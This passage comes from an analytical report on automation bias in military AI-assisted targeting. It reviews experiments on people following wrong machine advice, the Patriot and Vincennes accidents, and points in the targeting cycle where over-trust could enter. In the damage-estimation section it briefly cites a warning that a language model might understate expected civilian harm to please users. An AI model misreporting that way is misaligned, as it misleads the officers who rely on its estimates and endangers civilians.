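An analyst may also approve the tanker while believing that the label is wrong, because the commander has ordered staff to accept everything above 90 percent confidence. Whether the order caused the approval depends on what the analyst would have done without it. Softer pressure can have the same effect. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software was reliable but preferred to use it because it lowered their professional risk. Training in critical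 thinking would not remove such pressure.

### The founding experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran the best-known laboratory test of automation bias and published it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was sometimes wrong.

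Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 41 percent of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed an average of 65 percent of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Over all 100 events, the aided students did better than the unaided students, with about 89 correct responses against 84. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and, judging by the averages, about six fewer on the 12 on which it failed. According to the abstract of the published article, the unaided students outperformed the others, but this is true only of those 12 events.

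Professional pilots made similar errors. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist advised crews to shut down an engine that was not on fire. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75 percent complied, compared with 25 percent of crews who used a traditional checklist. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a later trial in which nearly every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire message. The pilots wrote afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

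More recent experiments use advice that participants believe comes from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 percent to 46 percent among very experienced readers. The experimenters had made up the suggestions, so the results show how doctors respond to supposed AI advice but are little evidence about any real product. Language models can have the same effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a leading model gave them wrong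 diagnostic advice.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's *Automation bias* (2011) reviewed 74 papers from several fields, selected from 13,821. Decision aids improved overall performance in most studies but introduced new errors. A summary of the review, Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care's *Automation bias* (2026), reports the review's pooled estimate that wrong advice from clinical systems raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent, a far smaller effect than in the mammogram study.

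Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group. This is a serious gap because people also make mistakes without an aid. The gap is partly unavoidable for commission errors because, as Skitka points out, nobody can follow a wrong instruction from an aid they do not have. The 65 percent figure therefore has no direct comparison, unlike the 41 percent figure.

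### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort. To test this, Skitka used written scenarios, including one in which 70 students imagined that a flight computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down. The students were told how reliable each source was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average was 0.01. With both sources in front of them, they mostly chose the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had followed wrong instructions because they did not look at the gauges, not because they looked and discounted them. The simulator group also underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent.

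Some people do look at the evidence and still defer to the machine, which suggests that they treat it as an authority. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants studied a stranger's record and then decided whether to cooperate with the stranger. Among those who judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6 percent cooperated without advice, and 44 percent did so when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. In another study they describe, 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI assistance and replaced their own assessment with the machine's in 67 of them. The switch improved the estimate in 29 cases and worsened it in 38, so strong automation bias affected only 7 percent of all estimates.

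People may feel less responsible when they share a task with a computer, as they often do when they share it with other people. In the simulator experiment, students who said the aid had let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). They answered that question after the flights, so some may have been rationalizing their errors. Skitka then compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind, although both members were responsible for monitoring the instruments. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, which probably made them poorer monitors than a dedicated checker would be.

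Goddard and colleagues list workload, task complexity and time pressure among the factors that affect automation bias, because all three use up attention. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In the pathology study, time pressure did not make experts switch to wrong advice more often, but when they did switch, their estimates were much further off.

Lyell and Coiera found that automation bias also occurs when people do a single task, though researchers had long assumed it was mainly a problem of multitasking. The single task was typically diagnosis, where verifying the advice was complicated. A pilot can check a fire warning against a few gauges, but a doctor who doubts a diagnosis may have to work through the whole case again. In targeting, checking what a building is now used for is more like rechecking a diagnosis.

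Some apparent deference to machines may instead be a preference for action. In Skitka's scenarios, when one source called for action and the other for doing nothing, students tended to follow the one that called for action. With an overheating nuclear reactor, for example, they tended to follow the computer when only it indicated a shutdown, and the gauges when only they did. Shutting down the reactor was also the cautious choice, so we cannot tell from this result whether people would lean the same way towards a strike.

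### How a reliable system can leave more errors uncorrected

Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy stayed high than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote this finding and infer that higher accuracy makes the bias more likely. That inference goes slightly further than the finding, which compared consistently high accuracy with varying accuracy. But the same mechanism could plausibly produce both effects, because people learn from experience how often a check finds an error. If the last 200 checks found nothing, the next one feels like a waste of time, whereas occasional visible failures remind users to keep checking.

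The number of errors that get through depends on both the aid and the people checking it. If an aid makes N recommendations with accuracy a, and people catch a share c of its errors, the number left uncorrected is N × (1 − a) × (1 − c). For example, an erratic aid that averages 90 percent accuracy makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and wary users who catch 70 percent of them leave 30 uncorrected. A steady aid with 95 percent accuracy makes 50 errors, but if its users have relaxed and catch 20 percent of them, 40 are left uncorrected, more than with the less accurate aid. These catch rates are invented, and with a smaller drop in vigilance the steady aid would come out ahead, so an armed force would have to measure how often its own staff catch errors.

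### When deferring is the right choice

Suppose an aid classifies buildings as military or civilian with 95 percent accuracy, and an analyst working alone is 80 percent accurate. Out of 1,000 buildings, the aid misclassifies 50 and the analyst 200. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 230 buildings, and the aid will be right on about 190 of those. An analyst who knows nothing else should therefore follow the aid when they disagree.

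Now suppose that 100 of the buildings changed use recently and the aid relies on old records. The aid is correct on only 60 of these and on 890 of the other 900, so its overall accuracy is still 95 percent. The analyst is 80 percent accurate on both groups.

| Rule | Errors on 900 unchanged buildings | Errors on 100 changed buildings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use own judgment | 180 | 20 | 200 |
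| Always follow the aid | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Follow the aid except on changed buildings | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The last rule is the best of the three, but it works only if the analyst can tell which buildings have changed. Otherwise, the analyst should keep following the aid and accept 50 errors. An analyst who follows the aid despite seeing that a record is ten years old shows automation bias, which causes up to 20 extra errors.

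The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, would cause many more errors in this example. It is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research from 2015 onwards in which people who had seen an algorithm err then overrode it, although it still outperformed them. An analyst who ignored the aid altogether after a few bad labels would go from 50 errors to 200.

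The table counts all errors equally and assumes that someone must decide at once, but a commander can often wait. If the force struck only buildings that the aid and the analyst had independently classed as military, it would hit a civilian building only when both were wrong, and both are wrong on only ten of the 1,000 buildings. Decisions on the 230 buildings where they disagree would be delayed. This protection depends on the analyst judging each building before seeing the aid's answer, or at least without relying on it. Sign-off from an analyst with automation bias adds very little independent judgment.

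### Patriot and Vincennes

Two air-defence accidents are the standard military examples of trusting a system too much and too little. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both can fire without human action in some modes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services used these systems.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to Kahn and colleagues, it found human and technical failures, and it faulted operating protocols, displays and software that did not suit the mission. The Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster, and its 2002 guidance made that mode the default. Critics said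 that crews trained by rote drills and got little practice in judgment. In some of the incidents, though, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the decision to fire on a misidentified aircraft.

Jovchevski and colleagues add that the operators complied even though they had noticed that some displays were wrong. If so, this was strong automation bias. But the Army had chosen the default mode and the drills, so part of what looks like misplaced trust was crews following their training. The same 2002 guidance warned that crews would have very little time to decide once the system had classified a target as a ballistic missile. With so little time, crews may not be able to use contrary evidence even when it is on the screen.

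In July 1988, while fighting Iranian vessels, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The crew had warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that the ship's Aegis combat system worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

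*What is Human in Judgment?* cites this account as an example of algorithm aversion and says the crew rejected the system's output. The 2024 study says only that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". Misreading a display during a battle is a different failure from reading it and deciding that the machine is wrong. The meaning of "identified" is also unclear, because Aegis operators can assign an identity themselves from an aircraft's position, speed, transponder reply and electronic emissions. The system may have supplied correct data without a correct label. The crew expected an attack and reported one, so confirmation bias explains the error at least as well as aversion does.

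Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that the Navy, unlike the Army, taught its sailors to put human judgment ahead of the system. The training manual they quote in support dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shoot-down, so it is weak evidence of how the Navy had prepared the ship's crew.

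## How often do people follow wrong advice in targeting experiments?

Accident reports like those on Patriot and the Vincennes can suggest that a crew trusted a machine too much or too little, but they don't show how often crews make either mistake. To measure that, researchers have to give people wrong advice on purpose and count how often they follow it. Few have done so with a military task, and their results differ widely. West Point cadets identifying aircraft switched to a wrong AI answer in about 8 percent of the rounds in which they received one. In two experiments with a simulated drone mission, a robot disagreed with volunteers at random, and they gave way in 58 percent of cases in one experiment and 67 percent in the other. The gap comes partly from what the researchers counted and partly from whether participants could check the advice.

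### The nine-country experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments. In 2022, polling firms surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

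Participants first did five practice rounds with no time limit and could see after each one whether they had been right. They then did ten real rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds per picture depending on the difficulty. After each answer, a "team member" offered an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described it as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in training, and its opinion was right or wrong at random. These three variations make eight conditions. In a ninth, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

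People changed their answer after 23 percent of the opinions. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. Among people who received AI advice, their model predicts that those with the least background switch in 20 percent of rounds, those in the middle in 25 percent and those with the most in 16 percent. They compare the higher rate in the middle group to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

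The curve is weaker evidence about over-trust than it looks, because it counts every switch, whether the advice corrected a mistake or caused one. Horowitz and Kahn report that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased, which suggests that knowledge helped them choose which advice to take. The fall to 16 percent is also doubtful. The published coefficients give that figure only for a perfect background score of 1, and the highest score in the sample was 0.86. At 0.86 they give about 19 percent, hardly different from the figure for complete beginners.

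Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice round wrong switched answers after more than 25 percent of AI opinions, compared with 18 percent for people with a perfect practice score.

### Cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because in the harder rounds a hidden feature could make the advice impossible to check.

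| Measure | West Point cadets | Similar civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was correct, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

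The second and third rows describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The advice was correct in about half of the 516 rounds, so participants had no wrong advice to follow in those rounds. The regression behind the third row therefore uses only the 870 rounds, across both groups, in which the AI was wrong. It also adjusts for practice score, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. The figure is 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3). The intervals do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

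Even the larger percentages understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 870 rounds appear to include those in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no right answer to abandon. If practice scores are a fair guide to first answers, cadets who had the right answer abandoned it about 11 percent of the time, and civilians about 35 percent. This estimate is rough because only the real rounds had a time limit.

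The 44 and 45 percent figures in the last row of the table are poor evidence of algorithm aversion in either group. Kahn and colleagues use that term for them, and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But if about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds came with correct advice, the 229 counted as rejections would be nearly 90 percent of them. Cadets who scored 77 percent in practice cannot have needed correcting that often. In most of those 229 rounds, the cadet probably already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

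### Training is only one possible explanation

Nobody in the experiment received any training, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the result as good news about training. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching is a likely cause of the result, since every cadet learns about AI and about decisions in combat, but they say they cannot prove it.

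The most serious rival explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. With two possible answers, guessing would score 50 percent on average, and the civilians scored 52 percent with no time limit. Their individual scores also varied only slightly more than they would from guessing. Most of them were close to guessing, and someone who is guessing can reasonably accept the opinion of a system described as extensively tested. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five two-choice rounds measure skill so crudely that the adjustment probably fails to remove much of the difference in skill.

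The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little since 2022, which is hard to believe of university students. All the cadets attended one American academy and 72 percent were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43 percent were men. The cadets earned a little course credit for taking part, but fewer than half of those invited did, so the participants may have been keener than the rest.

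In the regression, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, although people with more of it should have made fewer errors if education about AI were the protection. The regression tested for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the nine-country study. But switching in that curve peaks at a background score of about 0.42, according to the published coefficients, and the cadets' average was 0.41. The two studies weighted the score differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think the typical cadet was safely past the peak.

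One finding fits the training explanation better. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on such a description is sensible when it is true, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the one in training. A unit that relied on such descriptions would be vulnerable to an unreliable tool with a good reputation.

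A proper test would assign the training at random, or at least compare new cadets with graduating ones in the same month.

### Advice that participants could not check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. Their participants saw eight greyscale aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its answer, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its answers were random.

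| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final accuracy when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, participants still changed their minds in 65 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. Those who thought the robot more intelligent changed their minds more often, so politeness or obedience is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

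These figures count only disagreements, and the comparable estimate for the young civilians in the aircraft study is about 35 percent. The rest of the difference probably comes from the task. Participants in the aircraft study could look again at the wing and the guide, but in the drone task the symbol had disappeared. Participants had only their memory to set against the robot, their average confidence in it was about 55 percent, and nobody told them how they were doing. Much of this deference would not count as automation bias under the strict definition, which requires contrary evidence that the person could have used. It is still a warning for targeting, because a watch officer who receives a label and a confidence score, with the imagery in another system, is in a situation closer to the drone task than to the aircraft task.

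Holbrook and colleagues did not model their task on real targeting, and their participants were students and online volunteers. Participants were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests they took the simulated killing seriously.

### What military personnel trust and approve

Surveys of serving officers are more reassuring, but they measure stated trust rather than whether officers follow wrong advice. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to each rate their trust in nine imaginary military AI systems with randomly varied features. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko reports nearly 100 usable responses and says that the sample does not represent the US military.

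On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest level of civilian casualties lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Maximum precision raised it by 0.11 over moderate precision, international regulation raised it by 0.09 over none, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with shared control. An earlier survey by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), also found little support among future officers for handing decisions entirely to AI.

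Lushenko goes too far in taking the results as evidence against the idea that service members defer to machines uncritically. The officers read in advance how precise each system was and how many civilians would die, information that staff do not have when a recommendation arrives. A person can also sincerely distrust AI in general and still accept its labels after reviewing 200 of them in a night.

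*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to the real decision. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a replica of an AI targeting aid. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the recommendation reduced the aversion. University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* appears to describe the same project, led by Yahli Shereshevky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, which it presents as a comparison with traditional intelligence-based targeting.

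This is the best evidence that military personnel do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation. But people who prefer human analysts may still be unable to spot bad advice. They can be generally warier of AI and still approve a particular strike based on an out-of-date record. Reluctance to approve a strike with heavy collateral damage may also be ordinary caution, and refusing in a survey has no consequences for the war or the officer's career.

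Deference may not be specific to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. They then faced a dilemma that set soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. The dilemma has no right answer, so the study measures the advice's influence, not whether it led cadets into error. No comparison group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer because they were asked repeatedly.

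### Analysts, tired operators and language models

Few experiments cover the work that language models now do in intelligence and planning. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 30 people the realistic task of briefing a commander on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, using 50 news articles, only about a third of which were directly useful. In half of the conditions, participants had a tool that could answer questions, summarise articles and highlight names and places. Under time pressure, the group with the tool produced better assessments, and its probability estimates were closer to those of experts. Participants had to cite a source for every answer, which may have kept them engaged with the evidence. The experiment was designed to test the tool's benefits and included no planted errors.

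The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a non-military experiment by Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and colleagues that deliberately made wrong AI advice available to participants. With that advice available, accuracy fell from 27 to 9 percent and confidence rose from 30 to 76 percent. The share of people willing to answer "I don't know" dropped from 44 to 3 percent, and paying for correct answers barely helped. If analysts respond in the same way, the loss of "I don't know" would be the most damaging effect, because that answer sends a doubtful target back for more work.

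Whether people follow wrong advice in targeting experiments is an open question. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments because they sound authoritative, but it does not measure this effect. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a trial at the US Army's Command and General Staff College in which language models sped up mission analysis, the early stage of planning an operation. The trial's conclusion was that people still had to check the output for realism.

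Most experiments last minutes, but targeting staff work through the night, so fatigue is another gap in the evidence. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested software that pointed out possible threats during undersea threat detection. The software did not improve performance when people were alert. As they tired, their detection with the software held up, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A second reviewer who relies on a tired operator's stated confidence would therefore have a less reliable guide to whether a detection is correct.

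### What nobody has measured in a targeting cell

None of these experiments studied a working targeting team handling recommendations with known errors. Conditions in such a team differ from those in the laboratory, and the differences can make people either more or less likely to follow wrong advice.

In the aircraft and drone tasks, people gave an answer before they saw the advice. A Maven user usually sees the yellow box first, so has no earlier judgment to defend. The laboratory advisers were also wrong about half the time, and users have much less reason to check a tool that has been right for weeks. Both differences suggest that the cadets' 8 percent could be too low for real operations. But experienced analysts know their subject better than the cadets knew theirs, can consult colleagues, and know that people may die if they are wrong.

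The aircraft experiment also could not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only when advice arrived. As a result, nobody knows how often analysts overlook a launcher or a school that the software has failed to mark. Team decisions are also poorly understood. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with whole teams, partly because procedures can require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, even if no individual is biased.

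The number of recommendations also matters. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes between how these tools affect people's responses to a recommendation and how they affect the number of targets a force can generate and attack. The experiments address only the first effect. A team that halved its rate of accepting wrong recommendations but received four times as many of them would still approve twice as many bad targets.

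Armed forces already hold some of the data they would need. Analysts' verdicts on Maven's detections go back to its developers, so a rejection rate should be easy to calculate. An error rate is harder to calculate because someone has to establish afterwards which accepted targets were wrong. Analysts who confirm from the air that a building has collapsed may not learn who was using it.

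## At which steps of the targeting cycle does over-trust enter?

Nobody has published a count of how often targeting staff accept wrong recommendations, but enough is public about the procedure and the software to identify the steps where they could. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that an autonomous weapon can turn a false identification directly into a lethal attack, whereas a decision support system causes harm only if people act on its output. With a decision support system, several people must accept a wrong label before anyone fires, and each of them might reject it or trust it too much.

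Software is reducing the number of those people. Manson told Hendrix that the decision loop of the team building MSS included humans at six points. With the software, computers were replacing humans at three of those points, and the human at a fourth was becoming a supervisor. This account rests on reporting from 2023 and 2024, and Manson did not name the points. Where a computer has taken over a step, the risk of over-trust moves to the next person in line, who relies on output that no colleague has examined.

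After the strike on the school in Minab, Democratic lawmakers asked the Pentagon whether people review AI output "and at what point", according to Common Dreams. The ammunition depot from the river crossing can show why the timing of that review matters. Suppose the enemy corps moved its shells out of two of the five sheds three years ago and a food cooperative moved in, but the target record still lists all five as ammunition storage.

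In the table, "reported" means that someone has described staff relying on poor output or data at that step. "Inferred" means that the over-trust is deduced from public information about the display or procedure.

| Step | What the user sees | Independent evidence | Likely error | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | A ranked list of possible targets | Analysts' own study of the enemy | Omission | Inferred |
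| Identification | A labelled box on an image | The image itself, other sensors | Commission | Reported |
| Reuse of records | A database entry giving location and function | Recent imagery, local directories | Commission | Reported |
| Validation | A short summary of the folder | The full folder, vetting by other agencies | Commission | Inferred for the US, reported for Israel |
| Collateral damage estimation | Protected sites on a map, an estimate of harm | Observation of who comes and goes | Omission | Inferred |
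| Weapon pairing | Ranked aircraft and firing units | Weaponeering software, munitions specialists | Commission | Inferred |
| Legal review | The target package, perhaps with a machine-written summary | The original reports, the analysts | Commission | Inferred |
| Approval | The finished package | Live video, staff who know the evidence | Commission | Inferred for the US, reported for Israel |
| Damage assessment | Images of the struck site, earlier assessments | Local news, hospitals, aid organisations | Omission | Inferred |

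### Finding and naming the target

A bad list of nominations can look good because its mistakes are the targets it leaves out. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Developers have since retrained the models, but camouflage is still a problem. An interviewee from Ukraine's drone industry told the paper that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. In the river-crossing example, the software might lead staff to the old depot, which is on record and in the open, but miss the wood where the corps now hides most of its shells.

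At identification, the user sees a label and can usually check it against the picture, but even a correct label can mislead someone who reads too much into it. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft once built a Maven model with only two categories, people and vehicles, because finer ones were too hard. Experienced drone screeners could tell a weapon on somebody's shoulder from a grocery basket, sometimes by a difference of three pixels, but the model could not. Its "person" label therefore didn't help users judge whether someone was a fighter. The algorithms have improved since then.

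The design of the display can also affect how much operators trust a detection. Maven's developers had to choose between marking a person with a box and marking them with a blob, which could have hidden whatever the person was carrying. The first detections flickered because the software assessed each video frame separately and found the object in some frames but not in others. Operators found the flicker distracting, but it was also a crude sign of uncertainty. A steadier box may make a detection look more certain than it is.

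Wrong labels are hardest to catch when they fit the user's expectations. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of a system that looks for threats by analysing how people walk. It might mark a disabled civilian as a threat because its training data included nobody who moved that way, and an officer who already expected an attacker would probably not notice the mistake. This hypothetical example illustrates how automation bias and confirmation bias can reinforce each other.

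The 18th Airborne Corps does check this step. According to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*, observers stand over the analysts as the software labels an object a tank and the analyst confirms it. The corps repeats the exercise every 90 days and compares the results with a 2020 baseline. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, gave the system a "C" in 2024. These checks are a good way to find bad algorithms but probably a poorer way to detect over-trust, because analysts are likely to look harder when someone is watching.

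Old records are the best-documented weakness. A former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency told a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that facility records had gone years without review (recounted in Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*). The analyst added that Iran contained several hundred thousand possible targets, that staff had completed the full development work on just a small share of them, and that the agency's leaders considered the upkeep acceptable. This is one person's testimony, although Woodcock and Dorsey also cite press reports that agency staff knew parts of the database were outdated.

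Some records would be wrong even if staff followed the rule perfectly. If 2 percent of listed sites change use each year and staff review every record on a strict five-year rotation, about 5 percent of the records will be out of date at any moment. If nobody reviews the records for ten years, the share rises to about 18 percent. The 2 percent is invented, and the real rate surely differs between a missile base and a warehouse on the edge of a town.

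A user who opens the depot's record sees the same entry as before the cooperative moved in. Recent satellite images might show different lorries, and a local directory might list the cooperative, but somebody has to decide to check them. It is unclear from public accounts whether MSS shows the date of the last review beside each entry. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI can make faulty intelligence more dangerous without creating it, because the software carries old mistakes into many more decisions and leaves less time to find them.

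### From validation to damage assessment

The validation board sees a summary, which for the depot would show an image of five sheds and the words "ammunition storage". An analyst may have written half a page in the folder about odd traffic at two of the sheds, but a summary can easily leave that doubt out. In an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), Kevin T. Baker draws on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman to argue that plans always look complete afterwards because of what they filter out.

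Some board members may also be unable to see the evidence behind a summary. Probasco explains that MSS restricts data and adapts its interface to each user's role and clearance. This protects secrets and lets allies use the system, but it could also prevent a reviewer from seeing the one report that contradicts the summary. A more basic failure is to treat the software's output as the validation itself. Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, writes that Israel's Gospel and Lavender may have been intended as databases for analysts but appear to have been used in Gaza to validate targets.

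The damage estimate depends on the identification. If all five sheds are recorded as holding shells, the analyst has no reason to count the cooperative's workers, and even a perfect blast model will underestimate civilian casualties. The map can add to the mistake. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. A school missing from the register has no outline, and a busy analyst may make an omission error by assuming that the area is clear. Watching the site for a day or two could expose the error.

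A damage estimate that is too low can keep a strike from going up to the Secretary of Defense or the President for review, as well as reassuring those who do review it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that a language model might understate expected damage because it has learned to give users the answers they want. Researchers have seen models try to please users in experiments, so this is plausible, but there is no public case from targeting. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that over-reliance on computational models, even when their numbers are accurate, can displace the qualitative judgment needed to weigh civilian harm.

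In weapon pairing, a tool ranks the options for striking a target. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* calls this tool the AI Asset Tasking Recommender and reports that it considers which munition suits the target. It might wrongly rank a nearby jet with a large bomb above a drone 20 minutes away that could destroy the target shed without destroying the one next to it. The user can check the choice with a munitions specialist, but may see no reason to if the top option looks quick and feasible.

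Even a device much simpler than an AI system can produce a wrong output that looks right. Manson told Hendrix about American troops who called in a strike in Afghanistan in 2001. Their device's battery had run out, and when the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own. The weapon hit the Americans. The coordinates were in the right format, so only someone who compared them with a map would have seen the problem.

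The lawyer can ask whether the facts in the package justify a strike, but has limited means of checking them. If the package wrongly describes a food store as an ammunition depot, legally sound advice can still approve the attack. A machine-written summary could also leave out the one report that mentions food deliveries. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as AI tools become normal in both office and operational systems, staff may give up careful thought to work faster.

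By the time a target package reaches the approver, it contains an image, a choice of weapon, an estimate and several signatures. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), MSS helps move the package up the chain of command. The approver is the most exposed to other people's mistakes and usually has the least contact with the raw evidence. Blanchard and Bruun warn that such a person can become a "passive approver". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 testified that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

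Damage assessment could reveal the mistake, but it mainly checks whether the sheds are down and whether the enemy can still use them. Imagery would show both, but not who worked there. If no system raises an alert about civilian harm, staff may record a success. AFCEA reports that damage assessment was one of three things the corps still needed to improve in 2024. When nobody discovers at this stage that a target was wrong, staff have one more reason to trust the next recommendation.

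### What a list leaves out

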